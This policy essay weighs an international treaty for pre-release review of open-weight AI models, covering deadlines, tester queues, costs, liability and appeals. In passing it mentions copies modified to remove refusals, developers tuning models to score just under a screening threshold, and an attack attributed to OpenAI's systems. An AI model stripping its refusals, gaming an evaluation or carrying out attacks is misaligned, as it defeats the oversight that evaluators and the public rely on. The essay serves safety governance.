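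Guidance from the OPCW (2008) grades information by the damage its disclosure could do and by the advantage it could give a particular person or country. These criteria would be useful for sorting AI test results. For example, an overall score gives nobody much of an advantage, but an unfixed flaw in banking software gives a large one to whoever learns of it first.

The OPCW's confidentiality rules did not prevent a serious leak. In May 2019 an internal engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found after an attack in Douma, Syria, appeared on an outside group's website. The assessment cast doubt on whether the cylinders had fallen from the air. The director-general ordered an inquiry, and the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concluded that two people had deliberately broken the rules. Supporters of the Syrian and Russian governments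 called them whistleblowers, while the organisation stood by its published findings on the attack. A treaty body could make such a leak less damaging by including serious disagreements among its testers in the finding.

Under START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, each country shared directly with the other almost all the data that its missiles transmitted during test flights, according to Scher and colleagues. Each also provided any equipment and instructions the other needed to read the data. This let each country study how the other's missiles performed without receiving the missiles.

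AI testers could exchange similar records, with the settings, number of attempts and scores for each test. They would have to edit the records first because, unlike missile data, the log of a successful hacking test may contain a working attack.

### Whether to publish the results

Publishing the results would let people outside the review judge and use them. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that governments do not want to depend on companies' claims or on classified American assessments. When Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous for general release, AISI published its own evaluation within a week, warning that the model could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. Organisations that could not use Mythos still learned from the evaluation that they needed better defences.

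Publishing the test results would also let outside experts look for mistakes in the tests, and let other governments see whether the treaty body applied the same standard to American and Chinese models. A developer that wanted to challenge a refusal would know which findings it had to answer.

The case for withholding results is that a detailed report could help attackers and spoil future tests. If the report described how testers trained a cleared model to hack, anyone could download the model and repeat the training. Published test questions would soon turn up in training data and become useless as tests. Naming a model that was refused release would show thieves which company to target.

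Developers might also be less willing to cooperate if they expected publicity. The American executive order of June 2026 offers intellectual property protection and limits on disclosure to companies that volunteer for testing, according to NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). Developers' willingness matters less under a treaty that makes review compulsory, though they could still lobby their governments against joining.

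Most of these objections apply to publishing the details rather than the result. The treaty body could publish its decision, the scores, the test conditions and the file hashes, while keeping its questions and training methods private. It could report each software flaw to the software's maintainers and publish it only after they had a fix.

Withholding a cleared model's scores would achieve little, because anyone could test the published weights. Outsiders could not test a refused model, so they could spot a careless or biased refusal only if the body published its finding. The body could reasonably delay publication until the home state had confirmed that the developer's copy was secure, but it should not keep the finding secret permanently.

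## Review time and the volume of releases

Reviewers need time to test a model, keep it secure and write up their findings, and other developers may be waiting for the same testers. How long a developer waits depends on how the treaty counts time, how many models developers submit and how many teams can test them.

### When the clock starts and stops

A review deadline means little unless the treaty says when the review period begins. If it begins when the developer first makes contact, the testers could lose a week waiting for missing files. If it begins when the testers declare the submission complete, they can delay it for as long as they like. The treaty could instead give them a few days to list anything missing, and start the period automatically if they list nothing.

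The American framework leaves much of the process without a deadline. Executive Order 14409 gives officials up to 30 days with a covered model, but the text in the Federal Register sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. The 30 days end when the developer may share the model with "other trusted partners", so a developer could reach day 30 and still have no date for public release. Neil Chilson, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, points out that officials also have no firm deadline for advising on who those partners should be.

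The time limit on a review also has to pause sometimes. If testers need to ask about the model's settings, it is fair to stop counting until the developer replies, because the developer controls how long that takes. It is less fair to stop counting while governments consult one another, as American export officials can in their own reviews. If the developer replaces the weights during the review, the testers have to repeat at least some of their work, so the treaty should specify how much extra time a new version adds.

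### What silence means

Article IV of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, which governs training, has the most explicit rule on what happens when a reviewer does not respond. A member state reports any planned training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the run counts as approved if the International Superintelligence Agency does not respond within 30 days. But the agency can extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time. A member state can appeal an excessive delay to the agency's director or its Executive Council.

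This rule sets a deadline for sending a notice rather than for making a decision. An agency that always sent the notice on time could delay a run for years without refusing it, and a run would be approved by default only if the agency missed a notice.

Approving a training run by mistake does limited harm, because the agency can still monitor the run, ask for copies of the model and order a pause. If the agency's silence by day 30 also counted as approval for a release, the weights would go online permanently, and none of those powers would help. Unlimited extensions would also hurt developers more before a release than before a training run. A company waiting to train a model has yet to spend most of the money, while a company with a finished model has already spent it and loses ground whenever a competitor releases something better. Only the company's government could appeal.

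OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for American law, is more favourable to developers. It would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, within a period set by statute. If CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could deploy the model without penalty. OpenAI wants CAISI to be able to recommend changes but not to block a model, so the public would lose only a warning if CAISI missed the deadline.

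Khan's commentary *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which borrows OpenAI's title, objects that such a regime "binds least when capacity is thinnest". Khan would either fund CAISI to match its workload or replace automatic permission with a time-limited extension. The objection is even stronger for open weights, because they could not be recalled if the review found a problem after release. Automatic approval would also give developers a reason to lobby against the reviewer's budget and to submit models when the reviewer was busiest.

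If silence from the treaty body counted as refusal, a government could hold back a rival's models by keeping the body short of staff. The MIRI draft leaves this risk in place for training runs, which need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

The FRONTIER Act, a US bill that addresses a similar problem, would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. A developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

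A release review could use the same idea. The treaty body would have 30 days and could extend them once or twice, each time explaining in writing which test was unfinished and why it mattered. If it had not decided by the end of the last extension, the decision would go to the treaty's governing council, which would vote on a fixed date. The weights would then never be released just because a deadline had passed, and a reviewer could not postpone a decision indefinitely.

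### How long reviews have taken

The American 30-day review period looks like a political compromise. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14. David Sacks called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

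*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* also supports the cut, on the ground that 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, so a 90-day review of GLM-5.2 would still have been running when GLM-5.3 was ready.

Governments have sometimes taken much less than 30 days to review a model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives the dates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

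| Model | Period measured | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Announcement to the joint British and American report | 7 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview to reported clearance for a broad launch | 12 days |
| GLM-5.2 | Release to CAISI's published assessment | About 3 to 7 weeks |

These times are a poor guide to how long a full release review would take. Officials had already learned about GPT-5.6's capabilities before the preview began, so they had more than 12 days. The Kimi K3 report was preliminary and covered only hacking. The agencies did not report retraining either of the two Chinese models to bring out dangerous abilities, which is the most important test for open weights and probably the slowest apart from an uplift study, which would take even longer.

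Dean Ball, who thinks the executive order is a mistake, asks what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. With a closed model, they could mainly help defenders prepare. The time is more clearly useful in a review of an open-weight release, because testers can use it to find out whether the developer should publish the weights.

How much harm the delay does depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. AISI estimates that they trail by four to seven months in hacking.

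| Delay | Share of a seven-month gap | Share of a four-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% | 11% |
| One month | 14% | 25% |
| 90 days | 42% | 74% |

If only open models had to wait, a one-month review would widen the gap between open and closed models to between five and eight months. Users would get each open model a month later, and defenders would have a month longer to repair their systems. If closed models went through the same review, the gap would barely change.

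A month's delay to each open model could add up over several generations, because open-weight developers learn from one another's releases, and a company that starts from a competitor's published weights would start a month later too. This would not necessarily happen, since models that all arrive a month late can still improve as quickly as before. A month seems a reasonable time to spend testing a model that nobody can recall, but 90 days would use up so much of the gap that developers would have good reason to stay outside the treaty.

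### How many models would arrive

The number of submissions depends mostly on what triggers a review. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a count of significant AI models released in 2025, with 59 from the United States, 35 from China, and one each from France and Britain. These 96 models include closed ones, so the number of significant open releases must be lower.

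Counting models by training compute gives a similar order of magnitude. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, also including both open and closed ones. Even if developers had released all of them in the previous two years, that would be only 25 to 50 a year. The yearly number has probably risen since, as computing power has become cheaper. A trigger at 10^25 FLOP might produce hardly any submissions, because it would miss even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5.

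The leading Chinese developers Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek each released at least two open-weight models in the year to September 2026. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers of open-weight models that meet set standards. This would add American models to the queue for review.

Derivative models far outnumber new ones. Hugging Face alone hosts thousands of copies modified to remove refusals. If people had to submit 5,000 derivatives a year and a team could check each in a day, the checks would occupy almost 23 teams working 220 days a year. Testing new models would require additional teams.

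### How many teams the work needs

If developers submit 60 models a year, a plausible number for a trigger near 10^24 FLOP, and each takes one team 30 working days to review, the reviews take 60 × 30 = 1,800 team-days a year. At 220 working days a year, that requires 1,800 / 220 ≈ 8.2 teams, so nine would seem to be enough.

Nine teams would be busy 91% of the time. Nobody would have to wait if models arrived at even intervals and every review took exactly 30 days, but three developers may submit in the same week, and one model may take twice as long as expected. The teams would have little spare time to catch up afterwards.

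The effect is easiest to see with a single team. If submissions arrive at random and reviews vary widely in length, a standard formula gives the average wait before testing starts:

wait = *T* × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *T* is the average review time and *u* is the share of time the team is busy. With 30-day reviews, a team that is busy half the time keeps developers waiting 30 working days on average. At 80% the wait is 120 days, at 90% it is 270, and at 95% it is 570. The last step adds only about a twentieth to the team's work but more than doubles the wait.

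Several teams that share one queue do much better, because each model goes to the first free team. The same assumptions give these results for 60 submissions a year.

| Teams | Share of time busy | Average wait before testing starts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | More than 100% | Keeps growing |
| 9 | 91% | 26 working days |
| 10 | 82% | 7 working days |
| 11 | 74% | 3 working days |
| 12 | 68% | 1 working day |

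With nine teams, the average developer would wait 26 working days and then spend 30 in testing, about 11 weeks in total. That is more than a third of a seven-month gap and nearly two-thirds of a four-month one. A tenth team would cut the wait by more than two-thirds. A treaty body therefore needs some spare capacity, which finance ministries tend to dislike because it looks idle.

A single team could not meet a 30-day deadline even with no queue, because the review takes 30 working days and 30 calendar days contain only about 21. The body could put two teams on each model. If that halved the testing time, 12 teams working in six pairs would take an average of 17 working days from submission to finding. Some reviews would still run late, and under a rule of tacit approval those models would be released untested or partly tested.

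Splitting ten teams evenly between the United States and China, with each group testing half the models, would raise the average wait from 7 working days to 19, because one group could be overloaded while the other had nothing to do. This is a practical argument for a single international staff, or at least for letting each country's testers help with the other's backlog.

If submissions rose tenfold, to 600 a year, reviewing them would take 18,000 team-days, enough work for 82 teams. Nine teams could finish only 66 reviews a year, so they would need nine years to clear one year's submissions. Ninety teams handling 600 submissions would be as busy as nine handling 60, but the average wait would fall from 26 working days to about one, because one of the ninety would usually be about to finish. A large review body could therefore keep waits short while its teams stayed busy, if governments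 could staff it.

These figures are based on submissions arriving independently. Developers often rush to respond to a competitor's release, so real submissions would probably come in bunches and wait longer.

### The institutes that would do the work

If each team has five people and each person costs $400,000 a year, including computing and offices, 12 teams would cost $24 million a year and 90 teams would cost $180 million.

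CAISI has much less money than either twelve or 90 teams would need. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. Twelve teams would cost more than twice CAISI's entire budget but less than a third of AISI's. According to Khan, a draft bill in the US House implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, enough to fund twelve teams several times over, but not 90.

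Khan expects salaries and classified computing facilities to strain that budget more than ordinary computing would, because most evaluations run a model rather than train one. A release review would need more computing than Khan assumes, since testers of open weights have to train the model further. Hiring would still be difficult, because the people who know how to test advanced models mostly work for the companies that build them, and those companies pay more. Recruiting them into government also creates conflicts of interest, and OpenAI's proposal for faster hiring includes no rules to manage these.

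CAISI has had trouble keeping staff and leaders. The White House pushed out a new director in April 2026 after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. His successor resigned after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its evaluations. Former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

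The Asia Society describes a wider mismatch between authority and testing expertise. CAISI has the US government's largest group of people who can test advanced models, but it has no power over releases. The security agencies have more authority but less testing experience. The Energy Department does have testing experience, since its nuclear security agency and laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret facility since April 2024. Many Chinese agencies also have an interest in AI, but none has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of the country's most advanced models.

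A treaty body would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as national institutes, or borrow the institutes' staff. CAISI's testers already have other work, including evaluations of closed models under voluntary agreements with five American companies. If governments lent their best testers to the treaty body, their own reviews would slow down.

### Ways to shorten the queue

The body could save considerable work by basing the amount of testing on each model's likely danger. Suppose 40 of the 60 models need only a five-day check, 15 need the usual 30 days, and the five most capable get 120 days of work each, shared among several teams. The total is 200 + 450 + 600 = 1,250 team-days, almost a third less than the 1,800 needed to give every model 30 days, even though the most capable models get four times as much testing.

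Putting each model in the right tier is the hard part. Sacks says officials agreed that the American order should cover only models that make a real jump in hacking ability, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and not small updates such as the one from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* disputes this reading and argues that Opus 4.8 was substantially better at hacking than 4.7. GLM-5.3 was also a small update judging by its version number, yet Z.ai delayed releasing its weights for safety work. A short test of each new version would show which tier it belongs in more reliably than its name.

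Developers often publish several sizes of a model along with compressed copies, and testers could review these as one family. If the 60 submissions formed 20 families of three, a full 30-day review of one model in each family and a five-day check of each of the other two would take 20 × (30 + 5 + 5), or 800 team-days, which fewer than four teams could handle. The full review should normally go to the most capable model, but a smaller one may deserve more attention if it runs on an ordinary laptop or was specially trained in hacking.

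OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a later version of a model needs another evaluation. Under the book's draft treaty, the agency would approve a set of small changes to training in advance, and the developer would report them as it made them. A release review could clear routine updates the same way if a short test confirmed that dangerous abilities had not increased.

Outside testers could do some of the testing. OpenAI proposes that CAISI certify private organisations to carry out regular technical assessments of the most advanced developers, in addition to CAISI's own tests before release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) also assigns the licensing of evaluators to the federal government. Khan doubts that private assessors are necessary while only about five American companies build the most advanced models, because government staff could test those models directly and would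 not depend on the companies for payment. Khan accepts that a mixture of government and private testing might make sense if the number of versions grows. A treaty body could probably do most of the testing itself with 60 open-weight submissions a year, but it would need help with 600.

Licensing testers creates additional work. According to *The Frontier Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, the FRONTIER Act would require a single new office to license outside verifiers, review incident and risk reports, reconsider which developers the law covers, collect fees and advise on emergency orders. The office would have 180 days to write the regulations. A treaty body that spent its first year accrediting testers might have few people left to check their findings.

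The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the American government's classified tests. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from AI developers. The Federation concedes that adding an assessor takes extra time and resources but considers this manageable. The centres would be less suitable for an international review, because China is unlikely to regard a laboratory funded by the US Defense Department as neutral.

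Automated testing saves the most time when many models arrive. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, proposes that the NSA build a private hacking test and let anyone submit a model to it through an online portal. If a full review takes 30 team-days, reviewing 600 models in full would take 18,000 team-days. An automatic screen that takes one team-day per model to set up and check, and sends 60 models on for full review, would reduce the total to 2,400.

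| Arrangement | Team-days a year | Teams needed at full use |
|---|---|---|
| 60 full reviews | 1,800 | 8.2 |
| 60 models in three tiers | 1,250 | 5.7 |
| 60 models in 20 families | 800 | 3.6 |
| 600 full reviews | 18,000 | 81.8 |
| 600 screened, then 60 full reviews | 2,400 | 10.9 |

The saving depends on trusting the screen for the 540 models that nobody examines further. A developer with unlimited access to the portal could also adjust a model until it scored just below the limit, so the body should restrict the number of attempts and change the questions. Computers can speed up only part of the work. In the 2024 enclave trial, preparation by people took nearly all the time. OpenAI suggests that assessors use AI in their reviews, which could shorten the preparation too, but someone would have to check that the AI had not missed an ability or misreported a result.

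If a release reviewer received copies of a model during training, it could do some of its work before the waiting period. It could learn how to run the model, try some tests and reserve a team for the expected finishing date. The agency in the book's draft treaty can receive copies this early. Planned submissions would also be more evenly spaced, which reduces waiting even if the total amount of work stays the same.

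Tests of an unfinished model cannot replace tests of the final one, because much of the training that makes a model useful for hacking or long tasks comes near the end of development. Early access would also mean that the reviewer holds valuable weights for longer, which gives thieves more time to steal them. Early access is most useful for preparation, and the decision should rest on the files that the developer intends to publish.

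### Whether a queue favours large companies

Critics of pre-release testing argue that any wait hurts small companies most. A large developer can keep selling its existing models during a review and has lawyers and engineers to answer the testers' questions. A start-up may have only one product. If it spends $2 million a month, an 11-week review would cost it about $5 million before it could release anything. According to Hedlin, some open-weight developers already struggle to raise money because investors see less profit in weights that anyone can download for free.

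Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposal, which promises not to burden start-ups unnecessarily. Audits and evaluations would still act as a "tollbooth" when a start-up first built a model powerful enough to need them. This might protect the established companies, depending on where the threshold was set and who paid, but OpenAI specifies neither.

An official who controls the queue could also favour particular companies. Chilson worries that the lack of deadlines in the American order would let the government choose which companies succeed. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, perhaps a competitor in which he or his family had invested. In an international review, governments would be similarly tempted to favour their national champions.

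Supporters of testing can reply that most small companies would never enter the queue, because their models would fall below the threshold for review or pass a quick screen. This is a good answer for a company that adapts an existing model to a new business, but a small laboratory that trains its own highly capable model would still have to wait, because a review could not safely exempt that model.

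The treaty could still make the wait less unequal. Member governments could pay for the tests, so that developers owed no fee, and the body could help small companies prepare their files. It could take models in order of arrival within each tier and publish its waiting times, which would make favouritism easier to spot. It could also limit each developer to one model family under review at a time. Otherwise, a large company that submitted ten models in one week could unintentionally delay a start-up by months.

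## Who bears the cost of a wrong decision

Even a treaty body with enough staff and time would make mistakes. It could approve a model that turns out to be dangerous (a false clearance) or block one that would have been safe to publish (a false refusal). The two errors harm different people, and none of the treaty proposals specifies who would compensate them.

### The victims of each mistake

A false clearance mainly hurts people who had no part in the release. A criminal gang might use the model to lock the records of a hospital in a country that never joined the treaty, and the hospital might never learn which model the gang used. In the summer of 2026, writers at Lawfare, an American website on law and security, predicted that open-weight models would soon be capable of an attack like the one OpenAI's systems carried out on Hugging Face.

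A false refusal costs the developer its investment and also harms the people who would have used the model. The technology companies' open letter of July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* predicts that restrictions would hurt American start-ups and other businesses more than the leading AI companies, because those businesses have built products on models they can run offline and keep unchanged. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) say that openness lets outside researchers check a model, but also saves hostile governments years of work and billions of dollars.

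It is harder to identify the people harmed when a reviewer blocks a safe model than those harmed when a reviewer approves a dangerous one. Investigators can count the hospitals shut down by an attack that used an approved model. But nobody gets to use a blocked model, so nobody can show that it would have done no harm.

### When to clear a model

A simple rule weighs the two mistakes against each other. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *B* the benefit from releasing a safe one. Releasing the model brings an expected gain of (1 − *p*)*B* and an expected loss of *pH*. The gain is larger when

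*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

These numbers are invented to illustrate the rule. If a dangerous release does 99 times as much harm as a safe one does good, then *H* = 99*B* and the limit is 1/100, or 1%. Suppose 5% of submitted models are dangerous, so 1,000 submissions include 50 dangerous models and 950 safe ones. The tests wrongly flag 10% of the safe models, which leaves 855 with a clean result. The outcome depends on how many of the dangerous models the tests catch.

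| | Tests catch 90% | Tests catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models with a clean result | 5 | 20 |
| Safe models with a clean result | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Decision under the 1% limit | Clear | Refuse |
| Net effect of clearing every model with a clean result | Gain of 360*B* | Loss of 1,125*B* |

With the weaker tests, the reviewer should refuse all 1,000 models, including the 950 safe ones. The tests have to catch about 83% of dangerous models before a clean result is enough to approve a model. Developers of safe models have a strong interest in better testing, because a reviewer who has only weak tests may refuse their models even when the models pass.

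Good tests also lead to many false refusals. The better tests flag 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the models they block are safe. Refusing all flagged models is still right under the rule, because each has a 32% chance of being dangerous. A long list of false refusals does not by itself show that the reviewers were careless.

The limit depends heavily on *H*, which people dispute. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the main barriers to making biological or chemical weapons are skill, materials and laboratory access, and that closed models and foreign open ones offer much of the same written help. If that brings *H* down to 20*B*, the limit rises to 4.8%, and the reviewer could clear models that passed even the weaker tests. The argument is less convincing for hacking, since an attacker needs no laboratory.

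The limit is lower if a refusal is temporary, because people may then lose only the benefit during the wait for better tests. If waiting would settle whether the model is dangerous and would lose a quarter of *B*, the limit falls to about 0.25%. Reviewers should then delay even a model with a 0.6% chance of being dangerous.

No reviewer can measure these probabilities to a tenth of a per cent. The rule is still useful because it separates the technical estimate of *p* from the political choice of how much harm to risk for how much benefit. Governments could set the limit before testing begins and leave the estimate to the testers. The treaty body could also measure how good its tests are by secretly training some models to have dangerous skills, mixing them with real submissions and counting how many its teams find.

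### Why reviewers refuse too much

Reviewers also have careers to protect, and the same formula applies to them. An official who expects 999 times as much blame for a false clearance as for a false refusal has a personal limit of 0.1%. They would refuse the model with a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, even though the public would be better off if it were released. An official who expects no blame for false refusals has a limit of zero and would never clear anything.

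Drug approval provides the best evidence of this bias. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. Kelsey became a national hero, and in 1962 Congress tightened the rules. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that hearings to criticise the agency's approvals had been too frequent to count, but that he could not find any case where a congressional committee had investigated it for failing to approve a drug.

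The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding bad ones. Critics replied that the decline had started before the law and had also occurred in other countries.

A 2019 study by Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat compared, disease by disease, the harm from approving an ineffective drug with the harm from rejecting an effective one. The FDA's conventional standard accepts a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass a trial. The study found this too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and so gives them the most to lose from waiting. Accepting a chance of about 24% to 28% would be best for them. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the standard was too lenient, and the best level was 1.2% to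 1.5%.

Pressure from patients can also reduce the bias. AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and the agency sped up its reviews of drugs for life-threatening diseases. People with AIDS knew what they were waiting for, but a small business that would have built a product on a blocked model may never have heard of the model.

Reviewers of open weights have a better reason for caution than drug reviewers, because a regulator can take a harmful drug off the market but can't recall released weights. Fear of blame could still make them much more cautious than the potential harm justifies. A treaty body could counter this by retesting refused models as its methods improve and publishing how many it would now clear. Its governing council would then have to discuss false refusals as well as false clearances.

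### Making the developer pay

If a model does harm after reviewers clear it, its developer is the obvious party to hold liable. The developer knows the model best, and the prospect of paying damages would give it a reason to tell testers about weaknesses they might miss.

The Trump administration favours liability over new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks both think existing liability laws would work better. But legal experts told Eastland that those laws may be too weak, and courts have few precedents on who must pay when an AI system causes damage by itself. The user who gives the system its instructions may share the blame. If the model has open weights, the person who fine-tuned it is another possible defendant.

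Members of Congress want to make such lawsuits easier. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block releases, so developers could face both a review and a lawsuit.

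An opinion article in the Washington Examiner objects to making developers "indefinitely liable for what unknown third parties later build". The objection has merit because the developer of an open model cannot stop anyone from using or changing it. A treaty could limit liability to a fixed number of years and to abilities that the model had at release or that others could cheaply add. It could remove both limits for a developer that hid something from the testers.

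Even if developers were liable, many could not pay. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack that spread around the world in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage. A bill a tenth of that size would bankrupt a small laboratory that gives its model away. Victims would also have to link the attack to a particular model, and might then have to sue in the developer's country. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller claims, but victims would still bear most of the cost of a major disaster.

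### Making the home state pay

A government can pay more than a company can, and there is a precedent for making it pay. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state must pay for any damage on the ground caused by a satellite that it launches or that someone else launches from its territory. The victim's government makes the claim and does not have to prove that anyone was careless. In January 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay 3 million.

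A similar AI rule would make the home state pay for damage done by its developers' models. Victims could go to their own government instead of a foreign court, and the home state would have a reason to supervise its developers closely. The rule would also offset the home state's temptation to favour a national champion.

The comparison has limits. Canada could identify the debris as Soviet, while attackers can hide which model they used. A satellite can also fall without anyone intending it, but a person usually has to decide to misuse a model. Under strict liability, American taxpayers could end up paying for a crime that someone in another country committed with an altered copy of an American model. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to accept such liability without a cap on payments.

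A home state could also object that it had relied on the treaty body's tests. Charging the home state in full would be reasonable if it allowed publication without a review or withheld information from the testers. If the state followed the rules and the testers made the mistake, other members should share the cost.

### Making the treaty body or a common fund pay

Victims would find it very hard to sue the treaty body, because the treaties that create international organisations usually protect them from national courts. United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and nearly 10,000 people died. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and American courts dismissed their lawsuit because the UN had immunity. The US Supreme Court narrowed the immunity of some organisations in 2019, mainly for commercial activities, but testing a model under a treaty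 would probably count as official rather than commercial work.

Immunity is useful because if courts in every member state could order the treaty body to pay for wrongly clearing a model, its officials would have even more reason to refuse every release. But complete immunity would leave victims and refused developers with nowhere to bring a claim, so the treaty should include its own claims tribunal.

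International law also gives other states a possible claim. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed articles on the responsibility of international organisations. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments refer to them. Under the articles, an organisation must make good the injury it causes by breaching an international obligation. An honest mistake in testing would not normally be a breach. But if the treaty required the review body to test every open model with its refusals removed, and a team skipped that step, an injured state would have a much better case.

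Any money would ultimately come from the members, since the body would have little of its own. Under the articles, members should give an organisation the means to meet its obligations, but they generally do not have to pay its debts directly.

A common fund would spare victims from proving who was at fault. Governments set one up for oil spills from tankers. The ship's owner pays first, up to a limit, and the fund then pays up to a higher limit with money from companies that receive oil by sea. An AI fund could similarly collect from developers. If they paid $5 million for each of 60 submissions a year, the fund would receive $300 million annually and need about 33 years to collect $10 billion. Such a fee would also drive away small developers of free models. A fairer fund would charge AI and cloud companies according to their revenue, with governments covering the largest losses.

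The fund could also compensate a developer when the treaty body broke its own rules, for example by losing a submission. Compensating every developer whose model was wrongly blocked would be harder, because someone would first have to show that the model was safe. It would also give officials a financial reason to approve models they had doubts about.

### Whether clearance should block lawsuits

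Developers may ask for protection from lawsuits in return for submitting to a review. The best-known "safe harbour" proposal of 2026 for open weights, Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, would instead protect AI companies from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The companies could then work together on safety and against the theft and distillation of their models. In exchange, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

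The proposal would make a review more attractive to companies by linking it to an antitrust exemption, but that exemption does not affect a hospital's right to sue. Another protection is for companies that report critical incidents. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, President Trump's AI task force has urged agencies to limit these companies' regulatory liability. That limit would apply to action by regulators, not to claims by the people a company harmed.

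Under American law, regulatory approval of a medical product sometimes protects its maker from lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the FDA's full approval of a medical device blocks most lawsuits under state law over its safety. A year later, it allowed a patient to sue a drug company over an inadequate warning, although the FDA had approved the drug's label. Congress had written a clause limiting such lawsuits for devices but not for drugs. An AI treaty that didn't specify whether approval limits lawsuits would invite the same dispute.

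It would be a mistake to make developers immune from lawsuits over open-weight models that pass review. Tests miss abilities that users later bring out, and reviewers depend partly on what the developer tells them. A developer that could not be sued would also have less reason to look for problems the testers had missed. Partial protection is easier to defend. Clearance could count as evidence that the developer took reasonable care over the abilities the testers examined, unless the developer had concealed anything.

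If governments wanted stronger legal protection, they could combine it with a compensation fund, as the United States did for childhood vaccines in 1986. People who believe a vaccine injured them must apply to a federal programme, funded by a tax on each dose, before they can sue, and manufacturers are protected from most lawsuits. People harmed by a cleared model would need to know that the fund could pay them before they gave up the right to sue.

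### How a developer could challenge a refusal

A developer who is refused permission to release a model needs a way to challenge the decision, since officials make mistakes and sometimes abuse their power. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the US government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. There would be even fewer limits at the international level, because the MIRI draft lets only member states, not developers, start a dispute.

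The United Nations kept a list of suspected terrorists whose assets governments had to freeze, but the people on it had no independent way to challenge their inclusion. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had not had a fair chance to contest it. The UN Security Council created an independent ombudsperson the following year. Courts could treat an AI treaty body's refusals to allow a model's release the same way if the body offered no fair appeal.

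*Governing AI R&D*, by Mark and Scher (2025), sets out what American law would require of a licensing system. A company should receive notice of the decision, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. What further procedures it is owed depends on the importance of what it stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the burden those procedures would place on the government. In an emergency, officials can act before holding a hearing. Mark and Scher also suggest licences that expire unless the company renews them. That could work for a closed model, but nobody can take back published weights when a licence expires.

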